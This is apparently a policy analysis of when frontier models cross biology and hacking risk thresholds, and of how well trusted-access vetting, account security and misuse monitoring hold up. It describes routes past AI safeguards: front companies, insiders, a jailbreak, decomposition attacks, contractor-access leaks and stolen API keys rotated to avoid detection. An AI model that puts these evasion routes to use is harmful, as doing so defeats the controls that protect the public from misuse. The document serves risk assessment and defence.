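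Some evidence suggests that teams of biologists with trusted access would gain a lot. In an exercise that Anthropic ran with the consultancy Frontier Design Group, five PhD-level biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how crops could resist an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise had only five teams, and it was defensive and done on paper. Still, the people who benefited had the same kind of background as the customers of a life sciences program.

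Three things count against the inference:

- *Track record.* A newly created front company has no history. A rule requiring an established relationship would stop it, although programs that take open applications depend more on the quality of their checks.
- *Government help.* The US government, which is helping Anthropic build its life sciences program, may know about people and companies that a private reviewer would not.
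- *Time.* Months of requests would give the developer's monitoring many chances to notice.

None of these checks stops a small group inside a real institution. The group's employer has the track record, the government has no reason to object, and the group's requests about virus shells or toxins could closely resemble the approved work. Such groups must be very rare, but CB-2 requires only one, whereas CB-1 requires many. Although most approved laboratories are harmless, an analyst cannot assume that vetting keeps out CB-2 actors as it does most CB-1 actors. Until there is good evidence about how often vetting fails, the trusted-release date is the safer proxy for when CB-2 actors can reach the model.

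Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, so there is some time to gather that evidence. By that judgment, no configuration yet meets u(c) ≥ θ for CB-2, and all four of the threshold's dates lie in the future.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that for CB-2 a developer should argue that threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through "their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". This goal covers malicious customers who have been approved, since they use a product surface. But the measures Anthropic describes concern jailbreaks and unauthorized access, which leaves a gap because a customer who passed the vetting needs neither to misuse the model.

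### What the developers' frameworks attach duties to

The frameworks use different words for the moment when a duty begins. Google's Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors", so its P covers at least some of the people in both CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's Critical level in biology applies if a model can "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Experts are the people who apply for GPT-Rosalind, so the argument about CB-2 also applies to that level.

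| Framework | Operative words | What has to happen | Closest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology thresholds | "AI systems with the ability to" | Keep strong protections against misuse and theft | Existence |
| OpenAI, High in biology | "before external deployment" | Have safeguards against misuse in place | Trusted release |
| OpenAI, Critical | "irrespective of deployment plans" | Have safeguards during development | Existence |
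| Google, misuse thresholds | "prior to the first external deployment" | Assess the model's capabilities | Trusted release, with an exception for low-risk deployments |
| EU code of practice | "placing on the market" | Assess the risks and report to the EU's AI Office | First commercial supply in the EU |

Anthropic's policy lists its thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The biology thresholds depend only on what a model can do. The only usage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, where the danger is sabotage by the AI. Trusted access is not part of any threshold's definition, and appears instead in the next column, among Anthropic's protections, as "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards".

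According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the more ambitious measures have been recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. Crossing a biology threshold therefore no longer triggers an automatic pause, but readers can use the crossing date to know when to start asking for a strong argument that the model is safe.

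In OpenAI's framework, "external deployment" most naturally includes a release to vetted customers, so safeguards for a High model are due by the trusted-release date, and they can include the vetting itself. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, it still described the revision as future work. Whether OpenAI's partial pause on Astra satisfied the framework depends on whether the new security rules count as the promised standard.

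Google's duties mostly begin when a model leaves the company. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google reviews a detailed safety argument before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant capability level. Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments only for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A model that was dangerous in biology but used only inside Google would need protection against theft, but not the misuse safeguards.

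Under the EU's AI Act, "placing on the market" means first supplying a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges. That would seem to include a program for vetted laboratories. The EU date can differ from the global one. GPT-Rosalind, for example, was open only to US customers until May 2026, so its EU date should be May or later. One duty under the Act can begin before release. As Toh and Jain note, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and providers must notify the European Commission once a model reaches that amount or they know it will.

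Two developers have duties that can begin before the existence date. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. OpenAI calls for extra safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" Critical. When a prediction triggers either duty, an analyst should record the date as that of a forecast, since the capability may arrive later or not at all.

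In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and noted that its own framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. So a developer's voluntary commitments can apply to a model from the day it exists, while the legal duties apply only once customers get it.

### Matching the date to the purpose

No single date suits every purpose. If a law or forecast must use one, the trusted-release date is the best default for CB-2 and for Critical hacking ability, because it is at least partly observable and comes before most outside misuse. For CB-1, the general-release date is the better default if the analyst also watches for lasting jailbreaks and leaked accounts.

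| Purpose | Date to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when weights need protection from thieves | Existence | Test dates give only a latest possible day |
| Measuring how long defenders and governments had to prepare | Existence, to the next date that matters to them | A precautionary announcement may come before the capability |
| Deciding when vetting and customer security must work | Trusted release | Who counts as a tester; which safeguards the developer removed |
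| Estimating the risk from amateurs with known weapons (CB-1) | Actor reach by a large number of people; general release as a substitute | Jailbreaks or account leaks that last for months |
| Estimating the risk from skilled teams with novel weapons (CB-2) | Actor reach; trusted release as a substitute | The substitute assumes vetting could fail at once |
| Dating the danger from an AI that hacks systems on its own | Existence | Harm can begin during testing |
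| Settling a forecast about what the public can do | General release | Whether flagged requests still go to a weaker model |
| Checking compliance with a framework or law | The date that matches its operative words | Exceptions for small releases; different dates by region |

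## Estimating how often vetting fails

The gap between the trusted-release date and the actor-reach date depends mostly on how reliably a developer's checks keep dangerous applicants out. It could be years if the checks almost always work, or weeks if they often fail. Nobody outside the companies knows the failure rate, but the application rules, reported misuse and the record of older vetting systems help narrow it down.

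### What applicants have to show

OpenAI asks applicants for its biology tier to prove who they are, which organization they belong to and that they have authority to apply for it. The research must also fit the institution's mission. The customer then confirms that it has misconduct policies, a way for staff to report concerns, controls against insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the program. These confirmations are the customer's own statements, and a false one is a breach of contract. That deters an established university more than a company set up to get access.

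Anthropic's cybersecurity program requires different evidence at each tier. The table compares Anthropic's two lower tiers with the biology tier.

| | OpenAI, biology tier | Anthropic, Defense Access | Anthropic, Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations | Organizations and individuals | Organizations |
| Identity | Verifiable identity and authority to apply | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organizations add their legal name, address and registration number | Same as for organizations with Defense Access |
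| Professional record | Not itemized | A description of the applicant's security work | Certificates, accreditations, credited discoveries or redacted test reports, depending on the applicant |
| Intended use | Must fit the institution's mission | A description of how the applicant will use Claude | The same; in-house and government teams also confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance |
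| Staff | Insider-risk controls and a named overseer | Only account-security rules | Background checks, which the organization attests to |
| Target review time | Not published | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer |

The requirements for the Red Team list depend on the applicant. A security firm needs only one strong credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one must show that it has been registered as a business for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

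Anthropic vets the organization and the person applying, but not everyone who gets access. An organization with Defense Access can add staff with no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plans every user gets access automatically. Red Team customers can add only members of the team named in the application. Any estimate of vetting failures therefore has to count individual users, including those the developer never vetted.

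### Four ways to get past the checks

Vetting can fail when someone applies under another person's name. This is the failure identity checks are designed to prevent, and photo ID, a live selfie and a company email address all make it harder.

A front organization is a real company with real staff but a false stated purpose. Checking registration numbers doesn't help much, because a front can register like any other company. Track-record requirements, links to independent sources and reviewers who know the field work better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based user who posed as a manufacturer in the US defense sector while writing a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes this person worked with a Chinese defense manufacturer. It found the case by investigating how people were using Claude, and it does not describe the user as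 a vetted customer.

Identity checks do little to stop a genuine member with harmful intent, because the passport, employer and degree they submit are all real. Professional certificates also do little for CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, because dangerous teams are likely to have them. Anthropic's misuse report gives a cybersecurity example involving a hacker who Anthropic suspects belongs to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The hacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting software flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the hacker had also extorted. If that is true, the hacker had a genuine record of authorized security work.

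Background checks by the employer, references and continued monitoring have more effect on insiders. But even monitoring may not reveal what someone intends. In September, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) summarized five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could not determine whether the work was legitimate, because vaccine research can also help to engineer a pathogen (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). It banned the accounts anyway (FOX Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). Anthropic could at least read what these scientists had asked Claude, while someone reviewing an application sees only what the applicant chooses to write about future work.

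Use can drift beyond the approved scope when a customer who applied honestly later starts a riskier project, or when a colleague borrows the access for something else. No check at the time of application can catch this. OpenAI requires biology customers to report any material change to their applications in writing, but this also depends on their honesty. Repeat reviews and monitoring are the main remedies, though a mostly harmless record can make misuse easy to miss. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team developing software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work.

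In the misuse report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. The only misuse it describes on either class of model is one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. That is mildly encouraging about Anthropic's early partners, but only about 200 organizations had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing by June. If vetting failed for 1.5% of organizations, there would still be about a 5% chance of no failures among 200. The absence of cases therefore rules out only a failure rate well above 1%, and only if Anthropic would have noticed every misuse.

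### Evidence from older vetting systems

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because the same fragment can go into a vaccine or a weapon. They commonly compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and also check the customer, more closely if the sequence matches. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA in the name of an invented company and had it delivered to a London flat. In a much larger test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, disguising them with simple tricks such as splitting the sequence and attaching harmless DNA. Thirty-six of the suppliers sent the fragments.

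The MIT result implies that screening caught about 5% of attempts, but that rate doesn't apply directly to trusted access because it mainly measures how easily the orders got past an automated comparison, which is more like a classifier than an application review. The *Guardian* order is closer to the front-organization problem, but it is a single case from twenty years ago. Both tests show the weakness of examining customers closely only after a suspicious request, which OpenAI and Anthropic avoid by reviewing the customer first.

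The best-known insider case at a biological laboratory is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had studied anthrax at a US Army institute for about two decades and had helped investigators analyze the letters. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, no check of identity, employer or expertise would have kept Ivins out. The United States now requires people who handle the most dangerous pathogens to pass an FBI check of criminal and other records.

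This case allows a rough estimate of how rare such insiders are. If about 10,000 Americans a year have had this kind of access and there has been one lethal insider attack in 25 years, the rate is one attack per 250,000 person-years. At that rate, a trusted-access program with 20,000 users would have an average of 0.08 such people a year. Because the estimate rests on a single event, it is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.002 to 0.45 a year. It also leaves out insiders who wanted to do harm but never managed it, some of whom might succeed with a capable model's help. But a laboratory insider already has the pathogen, while a model's user would still have to obtain or make one.

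Fraudulent remote workers are the closest match to the false-identity problem. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognize cyberattacks, hired a North Korean worker who had used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. The worker passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the name belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 discovered the fraud when the worker's new laptop began loading malicious software. A US court later sentenced an Arizona woman to prison for a scheme that used 68 stolen identities to place such workers at more than 300 American companies.

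These cases show that a determined group can pass ordinary hiring checks repeatedly, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many impostors the same companies turned away. Anthropic's check of a physical ID, sometimes with a live selfie, is harder to pass than a check of a name against records, but an accomplice using their own face and passport could still defeat it. KnowBe4 caught its impostor very quickly, and a failure that short might not move the actor-reach date.

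### A worked estimate

Three inputs give a first estimate of how many ill-intentioned users get through:

- N, the number of people who seek access
- p, the share of them who fit the threat model and intend harm
- c, the share of those people whom vetting catches

The expected number who get through, written λ (lambda), is N × p × (1 − c). If these people act independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718.

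This example assumes N = 20,000, p = 1 in 10,000 and c = 80%, values chosen to make the arithmetic clear because no developer publishes them. On average, two of the 20,000 people intend harm. Vetting catches 80% of such people, so 0.4 are expected to get through, and the chance that at least one does is 33%. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced plans to go well beyond the first 10,000 ordinary subscriptions for scientists, which suggests that 20,000 is a plausible size for a mature program.

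The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the first example | Expected number who get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2,000 people | 0.04 | 4% |
| 200,000 people | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 ill-intentioned | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 ill-intentioned | 4 | 98% |
| Vetting catches 95% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Vetting catches 50% | 1 | 63% |
| Vetting catches 5%, as in the MIT test | 1.9 | 85% |

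The size of the program and the share of ill-intentioned applicants matter most, because each could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. Developers also know less about that share than about any other input. In the first example, only 2 ill-intentioned applicants would be expected to get in even with no vetting.

These chances can be converted into dates if the 20,000 people join evenly over a year and the program keeps growing at that pace. If 0.4 dangerous users get in each year, the median wait for the first one is about 1.7 years. At 4 a year it falls to about two months, and at 20 a year to less than two weeks. The date when vetted biologists first got a Mythos-class model is uncertain by more than two months. So once about four dangerous users a year get in, the median wait is no longer than that uncertainty, and an analyst may as well use the same date for the trusted release and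 the first dangerous user's access. With the example's other inputs, a program would reach that rate by admitting about 200,000 people a year. This could happen in cybersecurity, where Anthropic expects demand on a similar scale.

Whether the dates coincide depends on the threat model. Suppose a CB-1 threat model, which concerns amateurs with known weapons, needs at least ten ill-intentioned users before the danger is serious. With 0.4 expected to get through, the chance of ten is practically zero. The expected number would reach ten only if the program had about 500,000 people. For CB-2, one capable team may be enough, so the relevant figure is the 33% chance that at least one ill-intentioned user gets through.

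Three complications could change the result considerably:

- *Vetting catches some kinds of failure better than others.* Suppose one of the two ill-intentioned applicants is an impostor and the other a genuine insider, and that vetting catches 95% of impostors but only 20% of insiders. The expected number who get through rises from 0.4 to 0.85, and the chance of at least one to 57%. Raising the catch rate for impostors to 99.9% lowers that chance only to 55%, so better identity checks would barely help.
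- *Applicants can try again.* Anthropic allows a rejected applicant to reapply after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of being stopped, someone who applied five times would have a 67% chance of getting in. Reviewers who remember earlier attempts would do better, so c should describe each person and not each application.
- *Some who get in do not stay long.* If monitoring removes half of them before they have had the help they need, 0.4 becomes 0.2 and the chance falls to 18%.

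A developer cannot measure the overall failure rate just by auditing its customers. Even if it investigated all 20,000 users and found no ill-intentioned ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence, or three dangerous users in a program of that size. The catch rate is easier to measure, because testers can submit fake applications, much as the MIT researchers placed test orders. If reviewers rejected 40 of 50 fakes, the miss rate would probably lie between 11% and 33%. In the first example, that puts the chance of at least one dangerous user between 20% and 48%. Testers can imitate false identities and front companies, but they can only imperfectly imitate a real scientist with hidden intentions.

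### Wybitul's case for access controls

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that checking users is better than judging requests from their text alone. In the paper's example, a vaccine designer and someone trying to make a virus evade immunity both need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A filter that checks only the text must either refuse both or help both. An attacker can also use a decomposition attack, which breaks a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions.

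Wybitul would divide knowledge into categories and refuse questions in the ambiguous ones by default. Users could unlock a category by verifying their identity or credentials. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the system detected a question in a restricted category, it could refuse or, if it was unsure, answer and keep more detailed logs.

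The argument is strongest for requests that a model already refuses, because offering verification leaves legitimate users no worse off, even if they decline it. An ID check can cost less than $2 per user. Its main purposes are to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, so Wybitul does not rely on it to detect bad intentions.

The case is harder to make for requests that models now answer. To estimate the burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million Claude conversations for pathogen-related words and found that 0.85% would need verification even under a badly calibrated system that restricted every such topic. That is not far above the 0.5% of queries that existing classifiers wrongly refuse. But the conversations came from consumer accounts, and virologists would run into the restriction far more often.

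Wybitul did not test this conceptual proposal on users or attackers. Its safety depends on verification deterring "the overwhelming majority of adversaries", which amounts to assuming a high c. Narrow categories also reduce risk less than they seem to. Suppose only 2,000 of the 20,000 people in the example need the most dangerous category. If the two ill-intentioned people are among them, the expected number who get through is still 0.4. Narrowing helps only if the smaller group gets stricter checks that catch more ill-intentioned people. An insider with a genuine biosafety certificate would pass those checks too.

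Wybitul also acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate work needs, and that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Some countries have no equivalent certificates, which could exclude legitimate researchers, so Wybitul suggests that providers approve them by hand in the meantime.

### Who strict vetting shuts out

Some researchers already report being excluded. In a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan said that the university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so the virologist paid for a personal account and could not apply for the biology tier. The model had refused a question about whether acidity changes inside virus-infected cells. Another poster warned that such limits could add to the existing disadvantages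 of scientists in Brazil and other countries. A third argued that researchers in small laboratories commonly pay for their own accounts and cannot get an Enterprise plan for administrative or financial reasons.

In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user thought trusted access was available only in the United States. OpenAI's biology form has no such limit, but it does require an organization. The rules for GPT-Rosalind partly support the complaint, because laboratories at US universities have their own application route, the Rosalind Academic Plan, while other organizations need an Enterprise or Business agreement (OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Forum posts can't show how many researchers are affected, since satisfied users rarely start such threads. But they do show a real gap between the way these programs are organized and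 the way many scientists pay for software.

Vetting can turn away many honest applicants for each dangerous one it stops. If it wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants in the example, it turns away about 1,000 people to stop 1.6 dangerous ones, or roughly 600 for each. If stricter rules raised the catch rate from 80% to 95% but doubled the wrongful rejections, they would turn away another 1,000 people to stop 0.3 more, or about 3,300 for each. Turning away so many people may be worthwhile if one dangerous team could cause a pandemic. It is much harder to justify if the model is only near a threshold, or if most of the people turned away work on subjects such as diabetes.

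A PhD student in the same forum discussion proposed vetting individuals every year through a background check, proof of training, a search for published papers and a questionnaire, but acknowledged that background checks would be easier for US citizens than for colleagues abroad. Much like the checks on institutions, these steps would work fairly well against false identities and poorly against insiders. But individuals would lack an employer's oversight, and admitting them would increase the number of users. If another 20,000 people joined with the same p and c, the chance of at least one dangerous user would rise from 33% to 55%. Anthropic's cybersecurity program limits that risk by admitting individuals only to its lowest tier. OpenAI could do the same in biology by giving individual researchers access to routine virology and genomics while reserving the most dangerous topics for institutions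 that supervise their staff.

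## Allowing for stolen accounts and leaked access

Vetting screens only people who apply, so even a perfect review of applications would not stop an unapproved person from using an approved user's compromised account. The best-known leak of a restricted model involved Anthropic's first Mythos-class model and began the day Anthropic announced that model.

### The Mythos Preview leak

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's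 *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the Bloomberg report at greater length and describes how the group got in. The unnamed source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and still had permission to use some of them. The group then guessed where Anthropic hosted the new model, based on the company's past habits. Some of what the group knew about those habits came from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup.

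The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. Its members built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity requests, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also said they could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Anthropic's September misuse report, which covers the period of the leak, found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. This fits the source's account but only weakly supports it, because the group had chosen its requests to escape notice.

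In May, members of Congress from both parties wrote to the White House's national cyber director about AI and software flaws. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they called the incident "not model-weight theft". The distinction matters for dating when the threshold was crossed because a developer can close an account but cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. They also asked for a framework for how vendors should secure their environments and developers should revoke access.

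A more serious allegation followed in June, when *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person. It was unclear who the group was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions.

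Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gave a different version of the same allegation, in which the government suspected the group of using a jailbreak that Amazon had discovered. The jailbreak was for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public only that week, so the group would have had access for a few days at most. If the group had instead reached Mythos, its access could have started at any time since April 7.

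### Is April 7 an actor-reach date?

There is a reasonable case that April 7 was the actor-reach date for Mythos-level hacking ability.

Actor reach depends on what people can do with a model, so it doesn't matter that the group avoided hacking requests. The model was certainly capable of hacking. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published on April 21, so its access lasted at least 14 days. The only evidence that the group meant no harm comes from a participant, who had good reason to say so.

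The argument against using April 7 is that a threat model describes people who would do harm, and nobody has shown that any of the group's members would. If the ability to do harm were enough, every engineer at a Glasswing partner would count too. The actor-reach date would then be redundant, because it would always equal the trusted-release date.

The case against recording April 7 as the actor-reach date is stronger, so April 7 should instead become the earliest date in the range of possible ones. Before the leak, an analyst might have assumed that the partners' controls would keep attackers out for several months. A group of hobbyists got in within a day, and a criminal group with a similar contact could have done the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands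 of people at the partner companies probably had access and said a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the April incident alone doesn't support that, since a leak to one group is not evidence of a leak to another.

The group also got access through a contractor that tested models for the developer, not through a customer. Testers usually get a model before customers do, so a leak like this can put the date of actor reach before the date of trusted release. If the source was right about the other unreleased models, the group may have had some of them before any customer did.

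The leak changes very little for biology because it involves only a handful of people, while the threat model for CB-1, the known-weapons threshold, assumes a large number.

### How long an attacker needs

Whether a compromise matters depends largely on how long it lasts. The biological attackers that Anthropic focused on in 2025 need persistent guidance, because steps in a weapon project fail in ways nobody predicted and the attacker has to come back for help each time. If the developer closes the account after two weeks, the attacker keeps the answers already given but gets no help with the next failure.

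Hacking can be much faster. Anthropic describes a breach of a software company in which criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another breach, criminals went from one stolen developer login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They were using Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, all of which are less capable than Mythos. An exploit also keeps working after the account used to produce it is closed, until the victim installs a patch.

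A required duration (d) of one day is therefore reasonable for hacking. Some hacking projects take longer. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group whose automated search for unknown flaws in network equipment produced more than a dozen candidates in a month. But a project like that gives the attacker something useful before it is finished, which is less true of a biological weapons project.

### How many compromises last long enough

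Suppose a trusted-access program has 5,000 accounts, thieves or leaks compromise 1% of them each year, and the developer or the customer takes 14 days on average to cut off an intruder. These figures are assumptions, because no developer publishes them.

If 1% of 5,000 accounts were compromised each year, there would be 50 compromises a year. If each lasted 14 days, an average of about 2 accounts (50 × 14 ÷ 365) would be compromised at any moment, and the chance of at least one being compromised on a random day would be about 85%.

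The number of compromises that last long enough to matter also depends on how their durations vary. The simplest assumption is that an intruder is equally likely to be cut off on any day, however long the access has already lasted. Durations then follow an exponential distribution, and the share that last at least d days is e^(−d/m), where m is the average. With an average of 14 days, about 1.4% of compromises last at least 60 days, or 0.7 a year, and 93% last at least one day, or about 47 a year.

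The table shows how many of the 50 compromises would last long enough for different averages.

| Time the attacker needs | Average of 7 days before cutoff | Average of 14 days | Average of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 43 | 47 | 48 |
| 7 days | 18 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 days | 0.7 | 5.9 | 18 |
| 60 days | 0.01 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Cutting off intruders faster is very effective against slow projects. Halving the average time to cut one off from 14 days to 7 reduces compromises that last at least 60 days about seventyfold, but reduces those that last at least one day by only 7%. So for hacking, the developer has to prevent the compromise, while for biology it can also rely on noticing it within a few weeks.

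If compromises last 14 days on average, the median wait for the first compromise of at least one day is about 5 days after the program opens at full size. The median wait for the first compromise of at least 60 days is about a year.

These figures count every thief, but most thieves probably do not fit the threat model. If one in ten would use the account for serious hacking, the program would have 4.7 relevant one-day compromises a year and a median wait of about 54 days. If one in a hundred wanted to build a biological weapon, surely far too high a share, a relevant 60-day compromise would happen about once in 145 years. For slow biological projects, approved users who turn out to be harmful are therefore probably a bigger concern than stolen accounts.

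### Stolen and resold accounts

Some evidence suggests that 14 days is too short an average. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who broke into companies, stole their API keys (the long passwords that software uses to reach a model), and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a theft that ends within a day is unlikely to appear in a report.

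A stolen key also hides who is using it, because the developer's records attribute the requests to the legitimate owner. The activist switched between keys so that the requests would blend in with the owners' own. An investigator looking for suspicious customers may therefore find only legitimate ones.

None of these cases involved Mythos, but criminals have tried to reach restricted models. A Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking sites attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic reports that the keys in all of these thefts came from customers' systems and that its own systems were not breached.

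The lack of reported malicious hacking on Mythos is a rough check on the 1% assumption. If 5,000 people had used Mythos from April 7 to the end of August, that rate would imply about 20 compromises. Either the true rate is lower for a small group of carefully chosen partners, or the intruders did nothing that Anthropic recognized as malicious, as happened with the April group.

Stolen accounts also supply a large resale market. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* (Qian, 2026) examines the services that sell Claude to users in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. Claude has sold well on Chinese shopping sites since at least 2025, and by 2026 some resellers charged as little as 10% of the official price. Some of their accounts come from stolen credit cards, and others from free trial credit, shared subscriptions and discounts. Qian found it hard to verify the size of the stolen share.

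Resellers can replace banned accounts within hours, according to Qian. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Later that year, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

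An analyst should therefore measure how long a person has access, not how long each account lasts. If accounts last 14 days on average and the attacker can replace each one immediately, a 60-day project takes about five of them. Replacing accounts this way is realistic for Fable or Opus, which anyone can sign up for. It is much harder for Mythos, because each replacement would have to come from another approved customer.

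Sellers also cheat their buyers. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German security research center, who found that many had swapped in other models. One seller's version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' Claude logins. An advertisement for Mythos access is therefore weak evidence that anyone has it. Test results that only Mythos could achieve would be stronger evidence.

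### The account rules and when they took effect

Both companies have tightened their account rules during 2026. Phishing uses a fake website or message to trick someone into giving up a login. An ordinary security code offers limited protection because the victim can type it into the fake site too. Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a physical security key, does not work on a fake site.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | In effect |
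|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in, OpenAI | Individuals using its most permissive cyber models; organizations can attest to their own equivalent | June 1, 2026 |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in, Anthropic | Red Team and Specialized Access | Rules of October 6, 2026 |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in, Anthropic | Defense Access | December 15, 2026 |
| Replacing API keys at least every seven days | Anthropic's cyber program | Rules of October 6, 2026 |
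| No long-lived API keys | Defense Access | December 15, 2026 |
| Caps of 75 and 25 users | Red Team and Specialized Access, respectively | Rules of October 6, 2026 |
| Company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Red Team and Specialized Access | Rules of October 6, 2026 |
| Keeping data for 30 days by default | Users of Mythos 5.2 | By November 2026 |
| Withdrawal of access at any time for violations | Anthropic's cyber program | Rules of October 6, 2026 |

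Anthropic gives inconsistent instructions about API keys at the upper tiers. Its requirements for Red Team Access include replacing API keys every seven days, but its setup instructions require customers to turn API keys off.

A seven-day limit would have ended the three-week theft within a week, unless the thief could copy the next key too. Anthropic describes malware that kept collecting new logins from a victim's computer after the victim reset the old ones. Device controls protect better against this, but Anthropic requires them only at the two upper tiers, even though Defense Access also includes Mythos.

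The caps reduce the number of accounts a thief can target. Anthropic counts every administrator toward the cap, and an organization that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Anthropic relies on organizations to attest that they follow other rules, such as using controlled devices, but its own software checks the key settings before it activates a workspace.

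Because the account security rules took effect in stages, accounts were probably easier to compromise in some periods than in others. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber in May but did not require individuals to use its strongest account protection until June 1. By December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access customers will have had access to Mythos for ten weeks under the weaker sign-in rules. An analyst estimating a compromise rate should use a higher one for those weeks.

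These rules apply to customers, so they would not have stopped the April group. To prevent another leak like that one, Anthropic would need similar rules for the contractors who test its models.

### What the developer cannot see

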